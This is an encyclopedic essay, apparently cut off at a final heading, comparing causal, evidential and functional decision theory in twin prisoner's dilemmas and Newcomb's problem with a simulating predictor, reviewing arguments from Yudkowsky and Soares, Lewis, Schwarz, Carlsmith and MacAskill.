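# Functional and causal decision theory when another program mirrors the agent's choice

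## Two decision theories and what it means for a program to mirror a choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when the outcome of each option is uncertain. Its usual rule is to maximise expected utility, where utility is a number that represents how much the agent values an outcome. To calculate an option's expected utility, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If each dollar counts as one unit of utility, a gamble that pays $100 with probability 0.3, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 30. An agent who follows the rule prefers that gamble to a sure $20 but not to a sure $40.

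Causal decision theory (CDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) are both rules for maximizing expected utility, but they differ over which probabilities to use in calculating it. Under CDT, an agent should choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that CDT takes the dependence of an outcome's probability on the agent's choice to be causal rather than merely evidential. Under FDT, a newer rival, an agent should choose the output of her decision function that would go with the best expected outcome. A decision function maps beliefs, goals and observations to an action, and the agent computes it when she decides. The difference between the theories matters when another program computes the same function, or something close to it, and so produces a matching output that the agent did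 not cause.

### How each theory imagines an option

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write expected utility in a form that fits all the rival theories:

EU(a) = the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(a ↪ o; x) × U(o)

Here a is an action, x is what the agent has observed so far, and U(o) is the utility of outcome o. The expression P(a ↪ o; x) stands for the probability that o would occur in the imagined situation where the agent does a after observing x. The two theories disagree only about how to read the hooked arrow. For each option, the agent alters her model of the world so that she takes that option, then works out how good that world would be. The altered model is a hypothetical. Yudkowsky and Soares compare hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper, because the agent uses them to evaluate her options and need not believe them.

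Evidential decision theory (EDT), the older rival of CDT, is the rule that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news to learn she had done. For each act a, she supposes she has learned that she did a, updates all her beliefs accordingly, and calculates her expected utility, E(V | Obs = x, Act = a), where V is utility. She then picks the act with the highest expected utility. Causal and functional theorists both object that news is a poor guide to choice. Suppose an agent may take a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. Learning that a sensible agent took the $1 would suggest that she had a reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who pays $1,000 for $1 bills. But as things stand, taking the $1 would leave her with $99 less than taking the $100.

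A causal agent therefore needs something more than probabilities. She needs a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, and an operation on it that Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, introduced under the name do. An intervention do(Act = a) sets the variable Act to a, follows the arrows that lead out of it, recalculates everything downstream, and leaves every other variable as it was. The formula for CDT is then:

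CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

Under causal decision theory, an agent keeps its observations fixed and imagines setting its physical act directly to each option, changing only what the act affects. It then chooses the act with the highest expected utility. A correlation between the act and another event remains in the hypothetical only if the act causes that event.

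Newcomb's problem, the standard test case in this literature, illustrates the formula. An agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put the $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. The predictor has since left.

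The causal agent's predisposition affects her payoff along two paths. One is predisposition → act → payoff, and the other is predisposition → prediction → box B → payoff. The agent intervenes on the act, which doesn't change her predisposition, so the prediction and the contents of box B stay the same. Let p be the probability that box B is full. Taking only box B then has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever p is, so she takes both.

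The functional agent's graph has the same shape with a different node at the top. One chain runs output of the decision function → act → payoff, and the other runs output of the decision function → prediction → box B → payoff. She intervenes on the top node, so that both chains change together. If the function outputs "one box", box B is full with probability 0.99, for an expected $990,000. If it outputs "two boxes", box B is full with probability 0.01, and she can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. She takes one. The formula is:

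FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's probabilities, G her graph and x her observations. For each possible output a, the agent supposes that the function she is now computing gives a on exactly these inputs, and works out how everything that depends on that output would change. She then chooses the output with the best result.

The CDT and FDT formulas differ in the node on which the agent intervenes and in how they treat her observation. CDT conditions on the observation, so a causal agent discards every possibility that conflicts with what she has seen. FDT makes the observation an input to the agent's function. A functional agent who sees something new therefore intervenes on a different variable, the output of her function on the new input, and may still give weight to worlds in which she would have seen something else. The treatment of observations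 makes no difference in Newcomb's problem with an opaque box, but it makes a large difference when the agent already knows what the other program did.

FDT also appears inside its own definition, which looks circular. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent can have a variable for the output of her function without knowing its value, much as a person can write down "6288 + 1048" before doing the sum. A theorem Stephen Kleene published in 1938 guarantees that a program can contain an accurate description of itself. They prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy, a table of what to do on each observation, instead of a single action. The change affects some cases with several agents but none of the cases in their paper.

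### Subjunctive dependence

The arrow from the function's output to the prediction represents what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. According to FDT, this relation holds between physical systems whose behaviour depends on the same function. The arrow is not causal, because the predictor finished her work before the agent acted and no signal passes backwards in time.

Their illustration is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe, possibly of different designs, both adding 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows it too. Neither calculator affects the other, and both show 7336 because that is the sum. The inference isn't certain, because a cosmic ray might have struck one of them. Similarly, if a predictor's model of the agent is imperfect, the connection between prediction and choice is weaker but still exists.

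Any two calculators on Earth share much of their history, so a common cause might seem to explain why their answers match. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore imagine the second calculator on the far side of the universe, where aliens might have discovered arithmetic independently. The two machines would still agree, and a shared past would no longer be the obvious explanation. They take no position on what kind of thing a function is, and describe systems as depending on a function, not on each other, to keep the exposition simple.

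Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. Suppose a scribe watches a calculator in Paris and writes down its answer. If the calculator had shown a different number, she would have written that instead. She does no arithmetic herself, but her note depends on the sum through an ordinary causal chain that includes the calculator. An FDT agent thus keeps all the causal arrows that a CDT agent uses and adds others.

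The relation does not include coincidences. Suppose the Paris calculator is pink and a calculator in Tokyo happens to be pink too. If the scribe had bought a green one, the Tokyo calculator would still be pink. An agent who knew only the statistics might infer one colour from the other, but under FDT she has no reason to imagine the two changing together.

Programs allow a more exact statement of mirroring. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being a program S that receives an input X and must return either Y or Z. Returning Y has what Dai calls computational consequences: every program that calls S as a subroutine on X receives Y, and one can trace what each program does next. It also has logical consequences. Another program may never call S but instead call S′, a separate piece of code that always gives the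 same answer as S. The choice of an output for S then determines what S′ returns and what the other program does as a result. Dai also allows for an S′ that returns only the first bit of S's output, or one that agrees with S on only some inputs.

A neutral term for such cases, which assumes neither theory, is "mirrored output": an output of another program that matches, or systematically varies with, the agent's own output without being caused by it. The scribe's note is not a mirrored output, because the calculator causes it, but the reading on the second calculator is one. Two programs might also mirror each other by luck, or because someone selected them for their past agreement, so a mirrored output does not by itself establish subjunctive dependence.

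### Type, token and an impossible supposition

Yudkowsky and Soares borrow a distinction from the philosopher Charles Peirce to say what each agent intervenes on. A type is a kind of thing, and a token is a single instance of it. The phrase "a rose is a rose" contains two tokens of one type, the word "rose". A CDT agent intervenes on a token, the act that her body performs here and now, while an FDT agent intervenes on the type, the answer that her decision function gives wherever anything computes it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* uses the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action" in its shorter presentation of the theory for philosophers.

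An FDT agent chooses an act, as in the other theories, rather than an algorithm. When considering an alternative act, a CDT agent imagines her body moving differently, while an FDT agent imagines her deliberation ending differently.

A fixed function necessarily has exactly one output for each input. Just as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336 in every possible world, a decision function that returns "one box" on a given input does so in every possible world. To compare two options, however, an FDT agent has to imagine both outputs. At least one of these suppositions is logically impossible, which makes it a counterlogical. Classical logic doesn't help in working out what would follow from it, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement.

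Yudkowsky and Soares consider and reject a variant meant to avoid this problem, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function, rather than if her own function gave a different answer. Using a different function is at least possible, but the variant fails in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor forecasts the output of the agent's real function, d. If she imagines only that she herself runs another function, f, the predictor in her hypothetical still forecasts the output of d, and the forecast no longer matches her act. To restore the match, she must imagine the predictor forecasting as if d behaved like f, which is the same impossible supposition.

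They describe the problem as more technical than philosophical, but concede that FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning. As evidence that people can reason this way, they point to mathematicians, who reason sensibly about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison is limited because a mathematician does not yet know which of the two is impossible, whereas an FDT agent may be almost certain of what she will do and must still imagine doing otherwise.

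The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), their employer at the time, also argues in *New paper*, its post announcing the paper, that a CDT agent who always follows her decision rule must, like an FDT agent, evaluate options that she could not consistently take. This is true of an agent whose decision rule fully determines her behaviour. But the CDT agent imagines her body moving in an unexpected way, which is contradictory only if we add that her body carries out the function faithfully, whereas the FDT agent imagines the function itself having the wrong output, which is contradictory without any added assumption.

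### The graph is an input

The formula for FDT does not specify which arrows to draw in the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares first sketch a version that needs no graph. It uses an operator called true, which takes any sentence of logic or mathematics and updates the agent's probabilities as if that sentence held. With it, she could estimate how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false, and likewise how likely box B is to be full if her function returns "one box". They could not say how to define such an operator, so they require that the agent be given a graph showing what depends on the output of her function, and they reuse Pearl's do operator on that graph.

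CDT also takes a graph as input, but Pearl worked out how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares offer no equivalent method for subjunctive dependence. They call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT and leave open whether Pearl's framework could accommodate a solution. *Cheating Death in Damascus* adds a second gap. If a predictor runs a decent but imperfect approximation of the agent, the two outputs should still vary together, but determining how closely requires a measure of similarity between algorithms, which nobody has supplied.

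According to the same paper, an agent can infer some of the dependencies from her own conditional probabilities and, if she is unsure which graph is right, can weight each candidate's result by its probability and add them up. Neither method tells her which graphs to consider. When the other program is stipulated to be an exact copy of the agent, few people who accept FDT would dispute the arrows in the graph. But when the program only resembles her, two FDT proponents could draw different graphs, apply the same formula correctly, and recommend different acts.

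### Forerunners

The idea that an agent might be choosing for more than one body is older than FDT. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, called simulation the best example of a predictive process. The predictor puts a replica of the agent in a replica of her predicament and sees what it does. The replica could be a flesh-and-blood duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer, or a like-minded fellow prisoner. Lewis nonetheless sided with CDT, arguing that the agent has no effect on what the replica does. Douglas Hofstadter took the opposite view in the early 1980s with "superrationality", his name for the reasoning of players who cooperate because they expect equally rational players to reach the same conclusion. Leslie (1991) took Lewis's points further and wrote of "quasi-causing" whatever one's exact double does. On his account, an agent can have a bird killed in the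 double's half of the universe by throwing a stone in her own. Yudkowsky and Soares list Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) among works with similar ideas. Dai's 2009 post became the starting point of what its readers called updateless decision theory. Yudkowsky answered it the same month with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, whose one-sentence version is to choose as though controlling a logical output. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, extended causal networks so that the decision-maker appears in them as one of several correlated computations. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, addressed the choice of policies and the problem of logical counterfactuals, with the aim of designing AI systems that serve human interests. The 2017 paper gave the theory its present name and formula.

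### Where the theories agree, and the question for each case

All three theories give the same advice whenever the agent's act is correlated only with its own effects and with her decision function, on which the act depends. For example, someone might be deciding whether to switch on a lamp when pressing the switch is correlated with nothing else. Learning that she pressed it, setting the act by hand, and setting the output of her function by hand all lead to the same hypothetical, a lit room, so the three formulas yield the same number. The theories may still agree when this condition fails, for instance because one option is so much better than the other that the additional correlations don't change the choice.

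What predictors, copies and look-alikes do is correlated with the agent's act but not caused by it. An agent controls such a program, relative to a decision theory, if the program's output changes across the hypotheticals that the theory has the agent compare. Control in this sense doesn't imply physical influence, and an agent may control a program under one theory but not another. For example, suppose a program in a sealed room runs the agent's own decision function on the agent's own inputs. The program's output is the same in every hypothetical that a CDT agent considers, because her act has no causal effect on it. In an FDT agent's hypotheticals, the program's output changes whenever hers does.

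## Two identical programs in a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The players are usually different people, who may reason in different ways. If they are instead copies of one deterministic program and receive the same input, they are certain to make the same choice. Causal and functional decision theorists still disagree about what an agent should choose in that case.

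Yudkowsky and Soares introduce FDT with this game. An agent and her twin sit in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and must each cooperate or defect. They know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. Each cares only about her own money. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent defects** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

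Lewis described a game with these payoffs. Each player may take $1,000 or leave it. If she leaves it, her partner receives $1,000,000. Taking the $1,000 is defecting. An agent therefore receives $1,000 if she defects, plus $1,000,000 if her twin cooperates.

### The two calculations

A causal agent assigns some probability p to her twin cooperating. Her act has no causal effect on the twin's, so she uses the same p whether she imagines cooperating or defecting. If she cooperates (the top row of the table), her expected payoff is p × $1,000,000. If she defects (the bottom row), it is p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Defecting is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so she defects.

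An agent who can follow this argument can also foresee that her twin will follow it and defect, so she should set p close to 0. She then values cooperating at about $0 and defecting at about $1,000. Both twins defect and get $1,000 each. Her value for defecting was right, but her value for cooperating comes from the top right cell, in which she cooperates while an exact copy of her defects.

An agent using functional decision theory (FDT) draws a graph with one node for the output of her decision function and arrows from it to her own act and her twin's. If she sets the node to "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If she sets it to "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000. Neither hypothetical has the twins acting differently. She cooperates because it earns her $999,000 more. Under FDT, she controls her twin's act as well as her own, which she doesn't under causal decision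 theory (CDT).

A functional agent who has finished deliberating and feels sure that she and her twin will both cooperate still can't expect to collect $1,001,000 by defecting at the last moment. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this kind of last-minute switch in Newcomb's problem, and their answer also applies here. To work out what would happen if she defected, she has to imagine her function returning "defect" on this input, and in that hypothetical her twin defects as well. A last-minute change of mind would be one more step in the computation, and the twin would take the same step.

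Evidential agents cooperate too, because learning that one has cooperated is strong evidence that one's twin has as well. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among several agents, applies the example to AI systems. A standard "decoupled" agent defects, but the example suggests that an "embedded" agent, which recognises that its opponent works exactly as it does, should cooperate. Such an agent only needs to let its beliefs about itself inform its beliefs about its opponent, which EDT already allows. The twin case therefore distinguishes CDT from both FDT and EDT, but gives no reason to prefer FDT to EDT.

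### What the dominance argument holds fixed

The causal argument can also be made without p. One option dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better, with some specified part of the world held fixed. Here, the fixed part is the twin's choice. If the twin cooperates, defecting pays $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If she defects, it pays $1,000 instead of $0. Defecting pays more in both cases, so the agent apparently needs no opinion about what her twin will do.

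Comparing outcomes within each column is safe only when the columns don't depend on the choice. For example, a student might prefer not to have spent the week studying whether she passes her exam or fails it, but this doesn't show that she shouldn't study, because whether she passes depends on whether she studies. Causal and functional theorists can both accept this restriction on dominance arguments, but they disagree about which kind of dependence matters. A causal theorist holds the twin's choice fixed because it doesn't depend causally on the agent's act, while a functional theorist lets it vary because it depends subjunctively on the function that the agent is computing.

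Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the causal comparison ignores part of the world's structure. In their view, making the comparison means imagining that the agent's act changes while the behaviour of her decision function stays the same. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows the wrong answer to a sum.

The philosopher Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), denies that causal theorists imagine anything impossible. He argues that when we ask what would happen if an agent chose differently, we imagine that her decision function gives a different output and that she acts on it, which is a possible scenario. He adds that the detailed versions of CDT by Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms plainly avoid impossible suppositions.

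His reply is convincing for an agent on her own, but it is harder to defend when she has an exact twin. If the agent's function returns "cooperate" on this input, a twin that runs the same function on the same input without error also cooperates. To suppose that the agent cooperates while the twin defects, a causal theorist has to imagine that the two are no longer exact copies or that one of them has malfunctioned. Such a scenario is possible, so the charge of impossibility fails, but the agent is then evaluating cooperation by imagining that something she knows about her twin is false.

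Under FDT's own dominance principle, one output dominates another if switching to it is sometimes better and never worse, with the relevant subjunctive dependencies held fixed. For exact twins, this means comparing the top left cell with the bottom right one, so cooperating dominates. Yudkowsky and Soares add that EDT has a third notion, under which one act "dominates" another if it has higher expected utility conditional on performing it. They conclude that dominance cannot be a neutral test, because each theory's version restates how that theory constructs hypotheticals.

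That conclusion seems right, and it counts against the functional version as much as the causal one. The functional version is also more fragile. If there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray flips the twin's choice, cooperating is no longer "never worse", because when the flip happens an agent who cooperates gets $0 and an agent who defects gets $1,001,000. Cooperating still has by far the higher expected utility, but the agent now needs probabilities to show this. The causal version still holds, since defecting pays $1,000 more in each column.

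### Software twins and the distant arm

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds one version of this case more persuasive against CDT than any other. The agent is a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities copy it perfectly, move the copy far away, and run both in simulations that supply identical inputs: a room, a whiteboard and some markers. Each system can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself, which gives the same four payoffs as before. If the systems are so far apart that light cannot travel between them before both have chosen, physics rules out any causal influence between them.

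An agent that wants certain words to appear on its copy's whiteboard only has to write them on its own whiteboard. If it raises an arm, so does the copy. If someone offered it $10 million to make the two whiteboards differ, it would fail, however whimsically it behaved. Carlsmith concludes that the agent can move an arm in a distant room by moving its own, and that it controls the copy's actions in every sense relevant to its decision. He thinks that an agent who reasons "even if my copy cooperates, I would do better to defect" has misunderstood the situation, because it cannot defect while its copy cooperates.

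He also objects that a causal agent compares its options using numbers it doesn't expect to be correct. An agent that is 99% sure its copy will defect values cooperating at $10,000 and defecting at $11,000, yet it knows that it will receive $1,000,000 if it cooperates.

A causal theorist can accept every fact in this story, and she would have predicted that the whiteboards will match. The $10,000 is an estimate of what cooperating would bring about, given the agent's uncertainty about a copy it cannot affect, not a forecast of what the agent will have if it turns out to cooperate. She can also point out that the supposed control runs equally in both directions. Control normally runs one way, as when a driver steers a car, but the copy has as much claim to be moving the agent's arm as the agent has to be moving the copy's. Two televisions tuned to the same broadcast also match in every detail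 without either controlling the other.

Carlsmith accepts the symmetry. He writes that each twin is the other's puppet or, more accurately, that neither is a puppet and both are free. The comparison with televisions also leaves out deliberation, since a television doesn't arrive at its picture by considering what to show. Both of Carlsmith's rooms show the result of the deliberation that the agent is now carrying out. The whiteboard experiment cannot settle whether that is enough for control, because both sides expect the same outcome.

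Carlsmith thinks the case shows that CDT is wrong, but he doesn't treat it as proof of FDT. He says he isn't sure what is right, and he finds EDT more attractive than many philosophers do.

### Whether the twin's choice is already settled

Lewis held that defecting is rational no matter how alike the two players are or how certain they are that they will decide alike. He argued that a player's own choice does not affect whether she receives the $1 million, and that defecting adds $1,000 to whatever she gets. He granted that the players will make the same choice, so pointing this out does not rebut his argument.

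In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis connected the dispute with two kinds of conditional sentence. An indicative conditional states what is true if something else is in fact true, as in "If I cooperate, my twin cooperates too." A counterfactual conditional states what would be true if something were different. After both twins have defected, a causal theorist would say, "If I had cooperated, I would have received nothing." Lewis held that only ordinary counterfactuals should guide choice, and he set aside "backtracking" ones, in which we revise the past to explain how the different act could have come about. Both sentences about the twins can be true, so a causal agent can know that the choices match and still believe that cooperating would lose it $1,000.

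The claim that the twin's choice is settled whatever the agent does has two parts. The first is that the program and its input already determine the twin's choice. The second is that the twin's choice would be the same if the agent acted differently.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the first part effectively. If the agent is deterministic, her own act is settled in the same way, yet both theories have her compare several options, only one of which she can in fact take. They argue that any principled objection to the idea that an FDT agent can control the type would equally show that a deterministic CDT agent cannot control the token.

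Carlsmith makes the same point with dates. Suppose the authorities copy the agent on Monday and the two copies choose on Friday. On Monday there is already a fact about what the Monday program will output when it receives Friday's input. Many philosophers are compatibilists, who hold that a person can choose freely even if the past and the laws of nature determine her choice. A compatibilist who says the agent is free to cooperate or defect on Friday seems committed to saying that it is, in some sense, up to the agent which output the Monday program was always going to give. The output was the same all week, so the agent doesn't change the past. Someone could check that the output was the same by running an untouched, stored copy of the Monday program on Friday's input after the choice.

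This parity argument shows that determinism alone gives no reason to deny that the agent controls her twin, but it doesn't answer the second part of the causal theorist's claim. The agent deliberates in a machine connected to her own arm, so a causal path runs from her deliberation to that arm, but none runs to her twin's. The causal theorist can therefore explain, without appealing to determinism, why the agent controls her own act and not her twin's. The functional theorist replies that control shouldn't be judged by the causal path when both machines run the same computation. Neither side has refuted the other on this point.

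Determinism does cause trouble for CDT in other cases. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature together imply the agent's act, as surely as an infallible predictor could forecast it. A causal agent who imagines acting otherwise must therefore imagine a different past or different laws, although she takes herself to have no influence over either. Fusco (2023) defends CDT against a formal argument in Adam Elga's paper "Confessions of a Causal Decision Theorist", giving weight to the idea that laws act as predictors. Fusco also draws on decision dependence, the fact that CDT's advice in some problems varies with how likely the agent thinks she is to choose each option. CDT's advice does not vary in this way in the twin dilemma, because defecting leads by $1,000 at every value of p.

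### The argument from wealth

If many pairs of twins play this game, each twin leaves with $1,000,000 if the pair follows functional decision theory (FDT) and $1,000 if it follows causal decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a decision theory mainly by how much utility its followers achieve. They remark that followers of every theory would be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter had adopted FDT, and that it would be strange if the correct theory were one we would want to hide from her.

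The best-known answer comes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who helped to found CDT, and concerns Newcomb's problem, which Lewis considered the same as the prisoner's dilemma. They argue that if someone good at predicting behaviour rewards the people she expects to be irrational, those people will end up rich, but their wealth doesn't make them rational. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute a similar answer to James Joyce, another leading causal theorist, who holds that we shouldn't think less of an agent because her circumstances punish rational predispositions. Lewis answered that the two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because no million was available when they chose.

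The same answer applies to the twin game, even though nobody in it sets out to reward anyone. A causal agent's twin is going to defect, so she can get either $0 or $1,000, and she takes the $1,000. A functional agent's twin is going to cooperate, so according to the causal theorist she could have had $1,001,000 but settled for $1,000,000. On this view, the functional agent ends up richer only because her circumstances were better, and she still wasted $1,000, while the causal agent did as well as she could.

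In a later post, Schwarz illustrates the point with a dinner for decision theorists. Guests who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu, while those who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal theorists eat better, but this doesn't support their theory, because comparing results is relevant only when agents face the same choice. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that the host feeds people according to the theory they hold, whereas the payoffs in the twin game depend only on what the players do.

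The two pairs of twins faced different choices on the causal description, since one agent was choosing between $0 and $1,000 and the other between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. On the functional description they faced the same choice, between $1,000,000 and $1,000. Whether it is fair to compare their wealth therefore depends on which cells of the table belong in an agent's hypotheticals, which was the original disagreement. The $999,000 difference may still impress a reader who has not taken sides, but it isn't an independent test of the two theories.

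In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow (2021) offers causal theorists a way to keep some connection between rationality and money. A two-boxer in his dialogue concludes that the mark of rationality is creating wealth in the long run, not having it. If we measure the wealth an agent creates by what their own act adds, every defector in the twin game creates $1,000 and every cooperator forgoes it. On this measure the million is luck, but a functional theorist would say that the cooperator's reasoning produced it.

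Lewis asked whether his opponents must at least accept that irrationality can pay, and regretfully concluded that they need not. Suppose a reliable predictor announces that she will leave a million for anyone she expects to choose irrationally *by the evidential standard*. An agent who believes her will associate the million with one of the options. That association makes the option rational by the evidential standard, so it can't be the irrational option that the predictor promised to reward, and the story is contradictory. An evidential agent therefore can't know in advance, as Lewis claimed he could, that the rational choice will leave her poor. Lewis called the result a standoff. His argument seems to extend to functional agents whenever the reward depends on what their function outputs in the problem at hand, because they too would count the reward in favour of the rewarded option.

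Yudkowsky and Soares accept that agents can sometimes profit from following a bad decision theory. They imagine a rule that tells agents to pick whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor who enriches exactly those who follow it. We can dismiss that success because following the rule leads to poor choices in almost every other situation. They argue that causal decision theorists need similar evidence that FDT does badly in other problems before they can dismiss its success here, because the dispute is over whether cooperating is irrational.

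### Acts, dispositions and programs

Another reply accepts that it is better to be a cooperator but denies that this makes cooperating rational. In the LessWrong post *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) distinguishes between the things a theory can evaluate, such as acts, characters and rules, and also between a standard of success and a procedure for meeting it. In chess, the standard is checkmate, but a player who wants to win does better to follow advice such as not bringing the queen out early. MacAskill reads CDT as a standard for judging acts. He thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which procedure would earn an agent the most over a lifetime, and that the answer depends on the world the agent lives in. For example, if people burned followers of FDT at the stake, a parent who wanted the best for their daughter would hope she followed a different theory.

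MacAskill prefers what he calls global CDT, which applies the causal standard to everything, including character. It allows one to say that defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma and that a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. He says the second claim would hold if the agent will face the dilemma repeatedly, if her past conduct affects whether she gets opportunities to cooperate, or if others can tell what sort of person she is. None of these conditions holds for twins who play once in sealed rooms. In that case, global CDT favours a cooperative character only if the agent acquires it before the copying, so that her twin inherits it.

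Carlsmith thinks the argument for cooperating is about the act itself rather than the agent's character, and that the agent could make the argument just as well after the copying as before. He contrasts it with the thought that cooperating is an irrational act that the agent would benefit from being disposed to perform. The functional calculation also compares two outputs in the present problem and leaves out the other problems the agent might face in its lifetime. The distinction between acts and dispositions is therefore a reply to the argument from the average wealth of FDT agents, but not to the functional twin's original reasoning.

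Schwarz counts the twin dilemma among the cases in which an agent would be better off irrational, and in reply to a reader he agrees that twins who stay silent fare better. He still thinks that each twin should confess. He treats how to build an agent that prospers over its lifetime as a different question, and suggests that an engineer with that goal could build a causal agent with different values. In the table above, cooperating raises the twins' combined money by $999,000 whichever choice the other twin makes. For an agent who cared as much about her twin's money as about her own, cooperating would therefore dominate defecting in the ordinary causal sense. Such an agent would do well, but the example doesn't show what a selfish agent should do.

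Soares and Fallenstein consider the engineer's question with smaller payoffs. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A causal agent that thinks the other will cooperate with probability p values cooperating at 2p and defecting at 2p + 1, so it defects. If a programmer can alter one of the two agents after the copying but before they act, she should make it defect, and Soares and Fallenstein agree that CDT gives the right answer here. But if she is writing a program that will play against a perfect copy of itself, she should not write one that follows CDT, because both copies would defect and get 1 each, when cooperating copies would get 2 each.

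A causal theorist can consistently accept both pieces of advice. In the second case, the programmer's act causes the behaviour of both players, so her causal hypotheticals include only the two outcomes in which the players act alike, and under CDT she should write a program that cooperates. For the same reason, a causal agent who could bind herself before being copied would choose to cooperate. But the causal theorist rejects Soares and Fallenstein's further inference from the best program to write to the best act for an agent who is already playing against her copy.

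Yudkowsky and Soares defend that step by arguing that a correct theory should endorse its own use. A causal agent who expects to play such games will, if she can, modify herself to stop following CDT in them, but she will keep following it in any game already under way. They report that some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept this inconsistency over time as rational. Abram Demski, a researcher in the same tradition as FDT, argues in a reply to MacAskill's post that a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge agents by how well they handle that whole process. For the twins, the process includes the copying, and an agent who cooperates does better when judged from the start of it. Schwarz disagrees, holding that the circumstances that led to a situation are generally irrelevant to which choice in it is right.

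## A predictor that runs a simulation of the agent

In the twin dilemma, two copies of one program choose in separate rooms. If one copy instead chose yesterday, inside a predictor's computer, and the predictor filled one of two boxes or left it empty depending on the result, the game is a version of Newcomb's problem. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick analysed it in print in 1969. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking only one.

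Most versions of Newcomb's problem don't specify how the predictor works. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for a mental model of the agent, a set of notes or a computer simulation. Suppose here that the predictor is a program that simulates the agent. The day before she meets the boxes, the program runs her decision function on the input she will receive, including the sight of a transparent box A with $1,000 in it and an opaque box B. If the recorded result is "one box", the program puts $1,000,000 in box B. Otherwise it leaves box B empty. Suppose also that a random fault reverses the recorded result in one run out of a hundred, so the predictor is 99% accurate.

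### The numbers

At 99% accuracy, the FDT values are again $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. For a program with accuracy q, the two values are q × $1,000,000 and (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. They are equal when q is 0.5005, so she leaves the $1,000 behind even if faults make the program barely better than a coin. An evidential agent gets the same figures, as long as she isn't already certain what she will do. (In their evidential calculation, Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for one box, but this is a slip, since 99% of $1,000,000 is $990,000.)

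For a CDT agent, taking two boxes is still worth $1,000 more than taking one. If she expects to take both and trusts the program, she puts the probability that box B is full at 0.01, so two boxes are worth $11,000 to her and one box is worth $10,000. The expected value of taking two boxes is therefore the same under both theories, but the expected value of taking one differs by $980,000.

Carlsmith, who takes one box, still feels drawn to taking both. He describes a friend who can see into box B, an idea he borrows from Gary Drescher. If the agent asks which choice will leave her richer, the friend will answer "both", whatever he sees. A causal theorist can argue that it would be odd to reject advice she knows a better-informed friend would give. A functional theorist can reply that the friend would give the same answer whether the box was full or empty, so his answer gives her no information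 about the contents. An agent who acts on that answer has a decision function that returns "two boxes", and yesterday's simulation almost certainly produced the same result.

Carlsmith finds the causal answer even more tempting when he imagines that the predictor was his long-dead great-grandfather, who was right only 80% of the time and left the boxes in the attic. If the great-grandfather made his prediction by running the agent's decision function, then under FDT one-boxing has an expected value of $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000.

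### Why FDT needs no backward causation

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that a functional agent believes her choice today fills a box yesterday. The events happen in ordinary causal order. The agent's code exists, the program runs it, money goes into box B or doesn't, and the agent then runs the same code and acts. The functional agent adds only that yesterday's run and today's deliberation evaluate the same function on the same input, and the resulting value doesn't depend on when it is computed. When she imagines taking two boxes, she imagines that value being different, and with it a box that was empty from the start.

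A causal theorist can accept this account of the events and still hold yesterday's run fixed. The disagreement is the same as in the twin dilemma, except that one of the twins is a simulation that ran earlier.

### Lewis's argument that the two problems are one

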